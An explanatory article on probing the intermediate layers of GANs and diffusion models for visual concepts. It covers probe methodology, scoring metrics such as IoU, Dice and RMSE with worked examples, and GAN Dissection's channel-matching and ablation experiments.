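# Probing image generators: detecting visual concepts in the intermediate layers of GANs and diffusion models

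## Image generators, their layers, and how a probe reads them

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to test whether a simple function of those activations predicts some property. Image generators are neural networks that produce pictures from random numbers, often guided by a written description. To probe one, a researcher records its activations while it produces a picture of, say, a woman at a desk, then checks whether a weighted sum of them predicts where her face is or how far the desk is from the viewpoint. Most generators learn from pictures, sometimes with captions, but without labels for face positions or distances, so any internal map of these that a probe finds is a by-product of training.

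Probing work covers two families of image generator. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) produced the most realistic synthetic images of the late 2010s, and diffusion models overtook them around 2021. Here, "generator" means the network that produces the image, which is either the part of a GAN called the generator or the denoising network of a diffusion model.

The method came from research on image classifiers. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear classifier on each of many layers of a network to predict the correct class from that layer alone. They compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points at once, and insisted that the probes must never influence the network they measure. On ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the probes' error on validation images fell from 99%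 at the raw pixels to 31% at the last block they tested, rising only once, by one point. They also noted that a probe can predict something other than the classes the network was trained on, and suggested trying the technique on GANs next.

The error falls because later layers arrange the information so that it is easier to read. Each layer of a classifier computes its output from the layer before, so it cannot hold more information about the photograph than that layer did. Pixels contain everything needed to tell a lion from a savannah, but no weighted sum of pixels can separate the two, while a weighted sum of late-layer activations can. A linear probe, which uses only a weighted sum of activations, therefore measures how accessible a property is at a given layer, and is a poor measure of whether the information exists there at all.

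### How a GAN makes an image

A GAN starts from a latent code, a list of random numbers, and turns it into a picture in one forward pass. The training method goes back to Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, who set two networks against each other. The generator $G$ maps a latent code $z$ to an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ receives an image, either a real one from the training collection or one of the generator's, and outputs a probability that it is real. Both networks train on the same quantity:

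$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Training alternates between a few updates to $D$ that raise this value and one update to $G$ that lowers it. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the pair to police and counterfeiters. In theory, with enough capacity, training ends when the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones and $D$ outputs one half for every image. After training, developers normally discard the discriminator, and probing studies of GANs look inside the generator.

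Progressive GAN, introduced in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017), builds an image from coarse to fine. In the version trained on celebrity faces, a latent code of 512 numbers becomes a 4 × 4 grid with 512 numbers at each location. Later layers repeatedly double the grid's width and height, up to 1,024 × 1,024. From 64 × 64 onwards, they also reduce how many numbers each location holds, down to 16 at the finest size. A last layer converts those 16 numbers into red, green and blue values.

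Each of these grids is a feature map, with one activation vector for each image location. A channel, which some papers call a unit, is one coordinate of those vectors. Its values across the grid form an image with one value per location. At the 4 × 4 stage, each vector corresponds to a patch of 256 × 256 pixels in the final image.

A year later, *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, which changed how the generator uses its random input vector $z$. StyleGAN passes $z$ through eight small layers to produce a second vector $w$, also of 512 numbers, which sets the scale and offset of every channel at each of 18 image-making layers. "Latent code" can refer to either vector, but the training procedure forces only $z$ to follow a fixed random distribution.

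Karras and colleagues also tested what different layers do. They generated a face from one code but used another face's $w$ at some layers. Swapping $w$ at the 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 layers carried over the other face's pose, shape and any eyeglasses. Swapping it at 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 carried over smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open, and at higher resolutions it carried over mainly the colours. This was an intervention, a change made inside the network during generation to see whether the picture changes as predicted, and it needed no probe.

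The point about accessibility applies especially to GANs, because the latent code determines nearly the whole picture before the first image-making layer runs. (StyleGAN adds some noise later, which moves individual hairs and freckles.) So if a linear probe can locate the face at the sixth layer but not at the second, the layers in between converted the face's position, which the latent code had already set, into a form that a weighted sum can use.

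### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model works by repetition. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the recipe that later image models took up. Training begins with a real image $x_0$ and mixes it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, an independent random number for every value in the image:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\; \epsilon$$

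Here $t$ is the timestep, which runs from 1 to 1,000, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a preset number that shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. Together they set the noise level, meaning how much noise the mixture contains. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and predicts the added noise, $\epsilon$. Training reduces the squared difference between the prediction and $\epsilon$. The network uses the same weights at all 1,000 timesteps.

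Timestep numbers can be a misleading guide to how noisy the input is. On the schedule of Ho and colleagues, image and noise have about equal weights at timestep 250 (0.72 and 0.69), but by timestep 500 the weights are 0.28 and 0.96. So a study that probes "halfway", at timestep 500, probes a network whose input is mostly noise.

To generate, one starts from pure noise and runs the network. Its prediction says which part of the input is noise. The sampler removes a little of that, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, and runs the network again at the next lower noise level. Each such pass is a denoising step. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 of them, and later samplers manage with a few dozen or fewer. At any step one can also rearrange the mixing formula to get the network's current guess at the finished picture,

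$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},$$

where $\hat\epsilon$ is the predicted noise. Early in generation that guess is a blur.

Many recent models use a variant called flow matching, in which the mixture is a weighted average of image and noise, and the network typically predicts the direction from one to the other. The timestep convention varies between papers. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Why DiT Models Underperform as Representation Learners without Long Skip Connections*, set $t=1$ for the clean image, while *Mean Mode Screaming* (2026) sets $t=1$ for pure noise. Timesteps from different papers therefore cannot be compared without checking the convention.

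### Compression, U-Nets and diffusion transformers

Running a large network over every pixel at every denoising step takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, reduced it by first training an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image to a small grid and restore it. The diffusion model then runs entirely on the small grid, and the restoring network runs once at the end. In Stable Diffusion, the open text-to-image model built on this design, compression shrinks each side by a factor of 8 and leaves four numbers per location, so a 512 × 512 colour image goes from 786,432 numbers to a 64 × 64 × 4 grid of 16,384. According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), nearly all modern large-scale image generators operate on compressed images like these.

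The noisy latent is the compressed, partly noisy image that enters the network at each step. Unlike a GAN's latent code, which is a list of numbers with no spatial positions, it keeps the picture's layout, so its top left corner describes the picture's top left corner.

The written description, or prompt, enters by way of a text encoder, a language network that turns it into a series of vectors. Rombach and colleagues feed these into the denoising network through cross-attention. At each image location the layer computes a query from that location's activations, compares it with a key computed from each text vector, and brings in a mixture of text information weighted by the match:

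$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt d}\right) V$$

$Q$ contains the queries, $K$ the keys, and $V$ the text information to be mixed, and $d$ is the length of a key. Self-attention is the same operation with image locations in place of text, so every location can use information from every other. Because a text-to-image model mixes text information into its activations, some of what a probe detects may come from the prompt.

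Until recently, the standard denoising network was the U-Net. The original *U-Net* (2015) marked out regions in biomedical images. Its first half shrinks the feature map in stages while adding channels, its second half enlarges it again, and shortcuts copy feature maps from the first half to the matching sizes in the second. Diffusion researchers added attention layers. In Stable Diffusion, self-attention layers followed by cross-attention layers operate on grids of 64×64, 32×32, 16×16 and 8×8, as *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) describes.

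*Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) probes the self-attention layers of Stable Diffusion v1 for scene depth and foreground, and lists the layers' dimensions. The final column follows from the 512-pixel image size.

| Part of the U-Net | Self-attention layers | Grid | Channels | Pixels covered by one cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder block 1 | 2 | 64 × 64 | 320 | 8 × 8 |
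| Encoder block 2 | 2 | 32 × 32 | 640 | 16 × 16 |
| Encoder block 3 | 2 | 16 × 16 | 1,280 | 32 × 32 |
| Bottleneck | 1 | 8 × 8 | 1,280 | 64 × 64 |
| Decoder block 2 | 3 | 16 × 16 | 1,280 | 32 × 32 |
| Decoder block 3 | 3 | 32 × 32 | 640 | 16 × 16 |
| Decoder block 4 | 3 | 64 × 64 | 320 | 8 × 8 |

"Encoder" and "decoder" here mean the shrinking and enlarging halves of the U-Net, not the parts of the autoencoder around it. The table also shows that two layers of a U-Net usually differ in grid size and channel count as well as position. Any of these differences can change a probe's score, which complicates comparisons between layers.

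The diffusion transformer avoids that problem. In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, Peebles and Xie (2022) cut the noisy latent into small square patches and turn each patch into a vector, called a token. A 256 × 256 image has a 32 × 32 × 4 latent, which 2 × 2 patches divide into 256 tokens. The tokens pass through a stack of identically designed blocks, and a final linear layer turns each token back into its patch. The smallest model has 12 blocks with 384 channels, and the largest has 28 with 1,152. Because the number of tokens stays the same throughout the stack, the tokens at every layer can be rearranged into a 16 × 16 feature map of the same shape.

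Meng and colleagues write that denoising networks used to be U-Nets and are now mostly transformers, and *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) already described the U-Net as replaced in advanced models. Some of the newer networks still use cross-attention for the prompt, while others use joint attention, in which image and text tokens attend to one another but have separate weights. The best-known probing studies of diffusion models, from 2021 to 2023, used U-Nets, so their results come from a design that most new generators no longer use.

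### Making a probe

The first step is to generate a set of images and store their activations. A GAN produces one set of feature maps per image, while a diffusion model produces one at every denoising step. The 16 layers in the table hold about 11.6 million numbers per step, so a 15-step run takes about 0.7 gigabytes per image at four bytes a number. Storing the activations is still worthwhile because fitting a probe requires many passes through the data. With ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images a second through the network, but could read saved activations for 6,000 images a second from disk.

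A probe also needs labels. People can mark the images by hand, for example by selecting the pixels that show hair, but this is slow, so hand-labelled sets tend to be small. Another trained model, such as a segmenter or a depth estimator, can label the generated images instead. These labels are quick to produce but sometimes wrong, and a probe trained and tested on them measures agreement with the labelling model. Occasionally the experimenter already knows the correct label. *Mean Mode Screaming* probed a diffusion transformer for the noise level of its input, which the researchers had set themselves.

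From here on, the generator's weights stay frozen and only the probe trains. For a linear classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, the training problem is convex, so any minimum it reaches is a global one. For example, *Representation by Design in Generation* (2026) saved a diffusion transformer's activations for the photographs in ImageNet, the standard classification set, rescaled each channel by its mean and standard deviation on the training images, and fitted one linear classifier with a constant term for 60 passes over the data. It used the same means and standard deviations to rescale the validation images, so that no information from the validation set entered the rescaling.

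The probe must be scored on images it did not train on. Neighbouring cells in an image's feature map have similar activations and usually the same label, so a random split of cells would put near-copies of the training data into the test set. Splitting by image, as *Mean Mode Screaming* does, avoids this by keeping all of an image's cells in the same set.

Even a probe's score on held-out data means little without a baseline, because a probe can do surprisingly well on an untrained network. Alain and Bengio fit probes to a small, untrained classifier of handwritten digits. The probe on the raw input had an error of 8%, while a probe a few random layers later had an error of 2%. Random layers mix their inputs and transform them nonlinearly, which alone can make classes easier to separate. Researchers therefore fit the same probe to a copy of the generator with random weights, and credit only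 the gap between the two scores to training.

*Mean Mode Screaming* adds two controls. One refits the probe after shuffling the labels, which exposes a probe with enough free weights to memorise them. The other predicts the label from simple statistics of the input. This second control is essential for noise level, because the spread of values in a noisy latent changes with the amount of noise, so a probe could succeed using little of what the network computes.

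Repeating these steps at each layer gives a layer profile, the curve of probe accuracy from the first layer to the last. A diffusion model has one such curve for every noise level. These curves do not show that the generator uses what the probe reads, a limit that *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) states explicitly. Researchers use interventions to test for that.

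### The formula and the scores

When the label belongs to a whole image ("smiling", "outdoors"), the usual practice is to average the feature map over all locations and fit one weighted sum to the result. When the label is itself a map, the probe works location by location. Let $h_{ij}$ be the activation vector at row $i$ and column $j$ of a feature map with $c$ channels, and let $K$ be the number of classes. The probe is a table of weights $W$ with $K$ rows and $c$ columns, the same table at every location. It gives each location $K$ scores:

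$$s_{ij} = W h_{ij}$$

The grid of scores is much coarser than the image, so Chen and colleagues enlarge it before comparing it with the label:

$$\hat y = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{Enlarge}(s)\big)$$

"Enlarge" interpolates the grid of scores to 512 × 512, and softmax turns the $K$ scores at each pixel into probabilities that sum to 1. For a continuous property such as scene depth (the distance from the viewpoint to what the image shows), the probe has a single row of weights and no softmax, so the enlarged score is the prediction. Some probes, such as Alain and Bengio's, also add a constant to each score.

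Interpolation is a weighted average, so enlarging the scores gives the same result as enlarging the activations and then applying $W$. Enlarging the scores takes far less computation, because each cell has 2 scores but 1,280 activation values. The two methods are not equivalent for probes with hidden layers. Baranchuk, Rubachev and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Efficient Semantic Segmentation with Diffusion Models*, used small neural networks as probes and enlarged the activations first.

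Two scores that recur in this literature are intersection over union (IoU) and the Dice coefficient. Both compare $A$, the set of pixels that the probe assigns to a class, with $B$, the set that the label assigns to it. IoU is the area of the overlap divided by the area of the union, $|A \cap B| / |A \cup B|$. The Dice coefficient is twice the area of the overlap divided by the sum of the two areas, $2|A \cap B| / (|A| + |B|)$.

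$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

Dice and IoU both run from 0 to 1, and for a single pair of masks each determines the other, since Dice equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). A Dice of 0.8 therefore describes the same fit as an IoU of about 0.67. Dice is higher except at 0 and 1, where the two are equal. With many classes, papers usually give the mean IoU over the classes. Pixel accuracy is less useful, because if a face fills 5% of a picture, a probe that labels every pixel as background is 95% accurate.

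Continuous properties call for the root mean squared error, RMSE. For predictions $\hat d_n$ and labels $d_n$ over $N$ pixels it is

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac1N \sum_{n=1}^{N} (\hat d_n - d_n)^2}.$$

A lower RMSE is better. RMSE is in the units of the label, so two RMSE figures are comparable only if the labels share a scale. Suppose four pixels have labels 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the probe predicts 1, 2.5, 3 and 3. The squared errors are 0, 0.25, 0 and 1, their mean is 0.3125, and the RMSE is 0.56. Always guessing the average label, 2.5, would give an RMSE of 1.12. This baseline is the figure to look for in a paper, since a probe can learn the average even if it finds nothing in the layer.

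### A worked example

A layer in decoder block 2 of the table has a 16 × 16 grid and 1,280 channels, so one image at one denoising step yields 256 vectors, or 327,680 numbers. A probe that separates foreground from background has 2,560 weights, in two rows of 1,280. Only the difference between the rows affects the classification, so the probe amounts to a single direction in a space of 1,280 dimensions. 250 training images provide 64,000 labelled vectors for fitting the probe, though these vectors are far from independent.

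If the weighted sums at one cell are 1.2 for foreground and −0.8 for background, the foreground probability is $1/(1+e^{-2.0})$, or 0.88, because softmax depends on the difference between the sums, 2.0. That cell corresponds to a block of 32 × 32 pixels in the 512-pixel image.

The enlarged mask need not look blocky, however. Suppose the cell to the right has a difference of −1.0. The interpolated difference falls evenly from 2.0 to −1.0 over the 32 pixels between the two centres. It crosses zero two thirds of the way along, so the predicted edge is about 21 pixels from the first centre. A coarse probe can therefore place a boundary more finely than its grid, provided the strength of its scores varies sensibly near edges.

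We can illustrate Dice with a four-by-four-cell corner of the picture, leaving out the interpolation. A hash marks foreground.

```
label          prediction
. # # .        . # # .
. # # .        . # # #
. # # .        . . . .
. . . .        . . . .
```

The label has 6 foreground cells and the prediction has 5, of which 4 coincide. Dice is 2 × 4 / (5 + 6) = 0.73. The combined area is 7 cells, so IoU is 4/7 = 0.57. Counting pixels instead of cells multiplies every area by 1,024 but doesn't change either score. Thirteen of the 16 cells are correct, so accuracy is 0.81, which overstates how well the predicted mask matches the label.

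A probe that answers "foreground" for all 16 cells overlaps all 6 label cells, so its Dice is 12/22, or 0.55. A published Dice of 0.55 could therefore be a real finding if the objects are small, but it could mean nothing if they fill a third of the frame, because this probe would score about as well.

### Probing during generation and probing real images

Studies of diffusion models collect activations in two ways. Some record them at each step while the model generates a picture, then label the finished picture. Others start from an existing photograph. They compress it, add noise at a chosen level using the formula above, and run the network once on the result, keeping the activations and discarding the predicted noise. Baranchuk and colleagues used this second method in 2021, and the 2026 procedure of Meng and colleagues still follows the same steps.

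Tang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Correspondence from Image Diffusion*, explain why the noise is necessary. Generating a picture produces a complete record of the network's internal states, but a photograph has no such record because the model didn't generate it. A clean photograph also differs from the noisy images on which the network was trained, and adding noise makes it more like them. Tang and colleagues present the method as a simple approximation that worked well enough. Because a single draw of noise is arbitrary, they average the activations over several draws, while Baranchuk and colleagues keep one draw fixed.

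The two procedures require nearly the same thing of the network at low noise levels but differ at high ones. A noised photograph of a face still contains the face under the noise, so a probe that finds it shows that the network recovers hidden content. Early in generation, no finished face exists yet. The label comes from the picture that later steps will produce, so a successful probe shows that the activations already predict how that picture will turn out.

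The inputs differ too. A noised photograph is the kind of input the network was trained on, whereas during generation every noisy latent after the first is produced by earlier steps and carries their errors. The prompt also guides every step of generation, while a researcher using a photograph can choose whether to supply a description.

Researchers often choose between photographs and generated images based on convenience. Photographs come with human labels and established benchmarks. With generation, researchers can repeat a run from the same starting noise with altered activations and see how the output changes, which a single pass over a photograph does not allow.

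A GAN can't be given a photograph the way a diffusion model can, because its only input is a latent code. To get a GAN's activations for a real photograph, researchers must first find a code that produces a similar image. This is called GAN inversion, and Baranchuk and colleagues used it for comparison. The resulting activations are for the generated image, so human labels made for the photograph don't fit where the two images differ.

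## Single GAN channels that match objects

The simplest way to probe a feature map is to check, one channel at a time, whether high values fall on a particular kind of object in the finished image, such as sofas or trees. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) did this for whole layers of a generator, then switched small groups of channels off and on to see whether objects vanished or appeared.

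Bau and colleagues studied Progressive GANs trained on LSUN, a collection of photographs sorted by scene. Each generator learned from photographs of one kind of scene, such as kitchens or churches, without object labels. A feature map that leads to a picture of a sofa must encode the sofa somehow, and the researchers wanted to know whether single channels represent it.

### Matching a channel to an object

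A segmentation network trained on annotated photographs of scenes labeled the pixels of each generated image with 336 object classes, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. The researchers also split every object into top, bottom, left and right halves to find channels that match only part of an object.

To compare channel $u$ with class $c$, they enlarge the channel to the size of the image, which gives $r_u^{\uparrow}$, and mark every pixel where it exceeds a threshold $t_{u,c}$. The score is the IoU of the marked region and the segmenter's region:

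$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \wedge m_c(x)\big|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \vee m_c(x)\big|}$$

Here $x = G(z)$ is the generated image, $m_c(x)$ is the segmenter's mask for class $c$, the bars denote pixel counts, and $\mathbb{E}_z$ is the average over latent codes. The formula averages before dividing, so images with many sofa pixels count more than images with few.

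If the threshold is too low, the channel marks half the room, and if it is too high, it marks only a corner of the sofa. Bau and colleagues chose the value at which the channel's mask is most informative about the class:

$$t_{u,c} = \arg\max_t \frac{I\big(r_u^{\uparrow} > t;\; m_c(x)\big)}{H\big(r_u^{\uparrow} > t,\; m_c(x)\big)}$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one mask reduces the uncertainty about the other. The joint entropy $H$ is the total uncertainty about the pair. Their ratio is 0 for unrelated masks and 1 for identical ones. (It is also 1 for exact opposites, but those have an IoU of 0.)

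For a made-up example, suppose sofas cover 10% of all pixels and we try three thresholds on one channel.

| Threshold | Pixels the channel marks | Pixels marked that are sofa | $I/H$ | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 9% | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Middle | 10% | 6% | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| High | 2% | 1.8% | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Pixels above the high threshold are nearly always sofa, but most of the sofa falls below it. The middle threshold is the most informative and has the best IoU, though in general these can be different thresholds.

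The researchers set the thresholds on a separate set of images, then labelled each channel with its best-matching class. This is equivalent to a linear probe with one non-zero weight and a cut-off. It has almost nothing to fit, so it can hardly memorise its training data, but picking the best of several hundred classes inflates the scores somewhat.

### What the channels match

In a GAN that generates dining rooms, one channel in layer 3 matched tables with an IoU of 0.34. The tables differed in colour, material, viewpoint and clutter, so the channel was not responding to a single visual pattern. In a GAN that generates living rooms, a channel in layer 4 matched sofas with an IoU of 0.29. Both are highlighted examples, but the fits are still loose, since an IoU of 0.34 equals a Dice score of only 0.51.

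The threshold for counting a channel as a match was much lower, an IoU above 0.05 with pixel accuracy above 0.75. Two regions of equal size pass the IoU test if they share a tenth of their area. A channel can therefore match a large object by chance. If sofas cover 10% of the pixels and a channel marks a random 10%, the expected IoU is 0.053 and the expected accuracy is 0.82, which passes both tests. For an object covering 1% of the pixels, a random mask of the same size would have an expected IoU of only 0.005. A match with a small object, such as a lamp, is therefore much stronger evidence than a match with a large one, such as a wall.

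However, chance doesn't explain the overall pattern. Bau and colleagues found that the number of matching channels rose as a bedroom generator trained, along with the number of classes they matched and their average IoU. The matches also suited the scene. Kitchen generators had channels for stoves, cabinets and the legs of tall stools, and a conference-room generator had separate channels for people's heads and bodies.

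Two changes to the training method also increased the number of matches and made the images more realistic. Giving the discriminator statistics about how varied a batch of images was raised the number of object, part and material types with a matching channel by more than 40%. Normalising the activations at each location then increased the number of matching channels by 19%.

Channels matched very different things in different layers. In the living-room generator, which has 14 internal convolutional layers, the first layer had almost no channels that matched objects, apart from two that tended to match the ceiling. Layers 4 to 7 had many channels that matched objects and their parts. From layer 10 on, channels matched materials, edges and colours. This order agrees with what Karras and colleagues found by swapping codes in StyleGAN.

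### The check against human labels

The segmenter was trained on photographs, so it can mislabel generated images. It found "sky", "ground" and "building" in distorted images from an older GAN trained on bedrooms. Bau and colleagues removed most of these false labels by ignoring the channels that were most active on unrealistic images.

Human annotators also labeled the 512 channels in layer 4 of the living-room generator. For each channel, between five and nine annotators looked at the top-activating images with the active patches highlighted and described the patches in a word or two. For 201 channels, at least half of the annotators gave the same word. The automatic method assigned a label with an IoU above 0.05 to 154 of those 201 channels, and 104 of these labels matched the annotators' word.

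Most of the other 50 were near misses, such as "ottoman" for "sofa" or "curtain" for "window". New raters accepted 149 of the 154 automatic labels. The five failures arose mostly because people saw 20 images per channel, while the method used 1,000. One channel looked like a sofa channel in its top 20 images but covered mostly ceilings in the larger sample, so I'd trust the method over the people here.

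People named 47 channels that the method did not, partly because the segmenter's vocabulary is limited. For example, one channel fired on the white bars above and below a letterboxed picture, and the segmenter has no class for those. For the remaining 311 channels, about 60% of the layer, fewer than half the annotators agreed on any one word.

### Switching channels off and on

To test whether the matching channels help to produce the objects, Bau and colleagues used two interventions. Ablation sets a group of channels $U$ to zero at chosen locations $P$. Insertion sets them to a constant $k$, the channels' average activation at places where the object appears. The remaining layers, $f$, then finish the picture from the altered feature map:

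$$x_a = f(0,\; r_{\text{rest}}) \qquad\qquad x_i = f(k,\; r_{\text{rest}})$$

where $r_{\text{rest}}$ is everything the intervention leaves alone. The average causal effect of $U$ on class $c$ is the difference in how much of the class the segmenter finds in the two versions:

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}\big[m_c(x_i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}\big[m_c(x_a)\big]$$

They divide this by how common the class normally is, so that rare objects and common ones are comparable.

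Objects usually depend on more than one channel, so the next problem is choosing the group. There are about $4 \times 10^{35}$ ways to pick 20 channels from 512, far too many to try. Bau and colleagues instead gave every channel a dial $\alpha_u$ between 0 and 1. A dial at 0 leaves the channel alone, a dial at 1 applies the full intervention, and values in between apply part of it. Then they adjusted all the dials together by gradient descent:

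$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_{\alpha}\big(-\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_2\big)$$

The first term rewards a large causal effect, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises turning up many dials. Each channel's dial starts at a value proportional to the channel's IoU with the class. Half of the training locations contain the object, and the other half lack it but would contain it if every channel took its insertion value. At the end, the researchers keep the 20 channels with the highest dials and use them for every image.

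### What could be removed

In conference rooms, ablating a group of 20 channels erased most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on the group. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. The effect also depended on the scene. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs were from conference rooms. In some scenes, a visually similar object, such as a painting, replaced the window.

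Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is harder to remove when the training photographs almost always include it. Conference rooms practically always have chairs, so the generator never learned to make one without them. Another possible explanation is that 20 channels are too few. The living-room generator had 65 sofa channels in layer 4 alone, and if chairs are spread across as many channels in the conference-room generator, ablating 20 would leave most of those channels active. The experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

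### Why a door can't go in the sky

To insert doors into generated images of churches, the researchers switched on 20 door channels at a single location in layer 4. On a building, this often produced a door whose size, orientation and material suited the wall around it. It worked particularly well where there was already a window. The same change produced no door in the sky or on a tree.

Bau and colleagues followed the change through the later layers. On average it grew, peaking at layer 12, but it had a smaller effect on the last layers near trees and sky than near buildings. So whether the later layers amplify or damp the change depends on the surroundings. The researchers don't explain how this happens. A plausible explanation is that each later layer computes its output from all the channels in a neighbourhood, and 492 of the 512 channels at that spot, plus all of those around it, still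 have the values for sky.

"Door channel" can therefore mean only that switching on the group makes a door more likely. The surroundings determine whether one appears and what it looks like.

### Artifact channels

Some channels are most active on images with visible flaws. Bau and colleagues found 20 of these among the 512 channels in layer 4 by looking at the ten images that activated each channel most, which took about ten minutes. They then set the 20 channels to zero and measured the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images inside an image classifier and is lower when they are more similar. FID fell from 43.16 to 27.14, while zeroing 20 random channels left it at 43.17. People preferred the repaired image to the original 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% when random channels were zeroed.

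The 10,000 test images were ones that strongly activated the artifact channels, so the gain on ordinary output would be smaller. *On the Units of GANs* (2019), an extended abstract of the same work, gives different figures, 52.87 before and 32.11 after, but about the same relative drop.

The group also tried to automate the search. For each channel, they computed the FID of the 10,000 images, out of 200,000, that activated it most. The 20 channels with the worst scores included 10 of the 20 that people had picked.

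Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, found that this automatic version can backfire. Their alternative trains a classifier on 2,000 images that people had sorted into normal and flawed. A heatmap of the regions behind the classifier's decision then serves as a mask of the flaw, and channels that overlap the mask by IoU are the ones to ablate. They compared the methods on 1,000 flawed images from each of three Progressive GANs (FID, lower is better):

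| Treatment | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random channels ablated | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Channels with the worst FID ablated | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Channels matching the flaw masks ablated | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Matching channels weakened in several layers | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |

On faces, ablating the worst-FID channels did more harm than ablating random ones, and even the best method barely helped. People who re-examined the best method's output judged about half of the images normal. The repair sometimes also removed a person's glasses.

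Tousi and colleagues adapted the method to StyleGAN2, a 2019 successor to StyleGAN, by finding channels separately for each image. On 100 flawed faces, FID fell only from 117.91 to 113.08. *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?* (2022) also traced flaws in StyleGAN2's images to channels in the early layers and repaired the flaws by setting those channels to zero.

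### What the 2020 paper changed

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied the same matching procedure to a scene classifier and to Progressive GANs. They counted a channel as active wherever its value was in the top 1% of its values over all images and locations. This simpler rule replaced the most informative threshold. They also changed the minimum IoU for a match to 0.04.

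The two sets of scores are therefore not comparable, because the new rule is strict about large objects and the old one was lenient. If a channel marks only 1% of all pixels, its IoU with a class that covers 10% can't exceed 0.10. A class that covers a quarter of all pixels can't reach the threshold, however closely the channel matches it.

In a kitchen generator, matches peaked at layer 5, where 19 of the 512 channels matched whole objects, 41 matched parts, six matched colours and one matched a material. In the classifier, object channels were most common in the last convolutional layer, which makes sense because a classifier outputs a category, while a generator outputs pixels. The generator's matches may decline after layer 5 partly because later layers have fewer channels. After layer 6, the number of channels halves at each new resolution, down to 32 in layer 14.

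The paper also reports that the segmenter's mean IoU on real photographs is 23.4% over object classes, 28.8% over parts and 54.2% over materials. It presumably does better than average on common objects. Still, with a reference this inaccurate, a channel's low IoU may be due to the segmenter's errors as much as to a poor match between the channel and the object.

For interventions, Bau and colleagues ranked channels by IoU alone. Ablating the 20 best tree channels in layer 4 of a church generator removed 53.3% of tree pixels over 10,000 images and left the buildings intact. Walls and windows appeared where trees had stood. Bau and colleagues take this as a sign that the generator computes parts of the building that the tree then hides. The later layers could equally be filling the gap with whatever suits the surroundings, as they do with inserted doors.

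### Newer GANs and diffusion transformers

StyleGAN made single channels easier to study because it sets a separate scale for each one. *Editing in Style* (Collins et al., 2020) used these scales to change one object in a picture without changing the rest. According to *StyleFusion* (2021), the method squares a channel's activations and calculates what share of the total falls inside a region such as the eyes or the hair. A share of 1 means the channel is active only in that region. Unlike IoU, this score doesn't penalise a channel for covering only a small part of the region.

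*StyleSpace Analysis* (2020) changed the channel scales in StyleGAN2 one at a time and observed what changed in the image. In a generator of cars, 913 channels had a local effect, a third of them on windows and just over a quarter on wheels. For each region, between four and ten of the ten most localised channels controlled something the researchers found meaningful. Because the method begins by intervening on the channels, its results are evidence about what they cause.

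Both approaches need a list of regions. In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) used other vision networks as the reference instead. They generated 1,600 images with a GAN, ran them through networks trained to recognise images, and correlated every GAN channel with every channel of the other network across all images and locations. Two channels matched if each was among the other's five most correlated. The method worked on BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL, and typically found around 50 shared concepts, including contours, shading and skin tone, which a segmenter has no labels for.

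Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to diffusion models in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They matched channels in diffusion transformers of up to 4 billion parameters, including a FLUX.2 model, to channels in image-recognition networks of similar size. They compared the hidden values of the two-layer network inside each transformer block, and kept only pairs in which each channel was the other's best match.

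Matching channels turned up at every size, but their number grew only as the total number of channels raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. Ten times as many channels means three to five times as many matches, so the share of channels that match falls to between a third and a half of its previous value. Untrained networks had few matches and showed no such trend.

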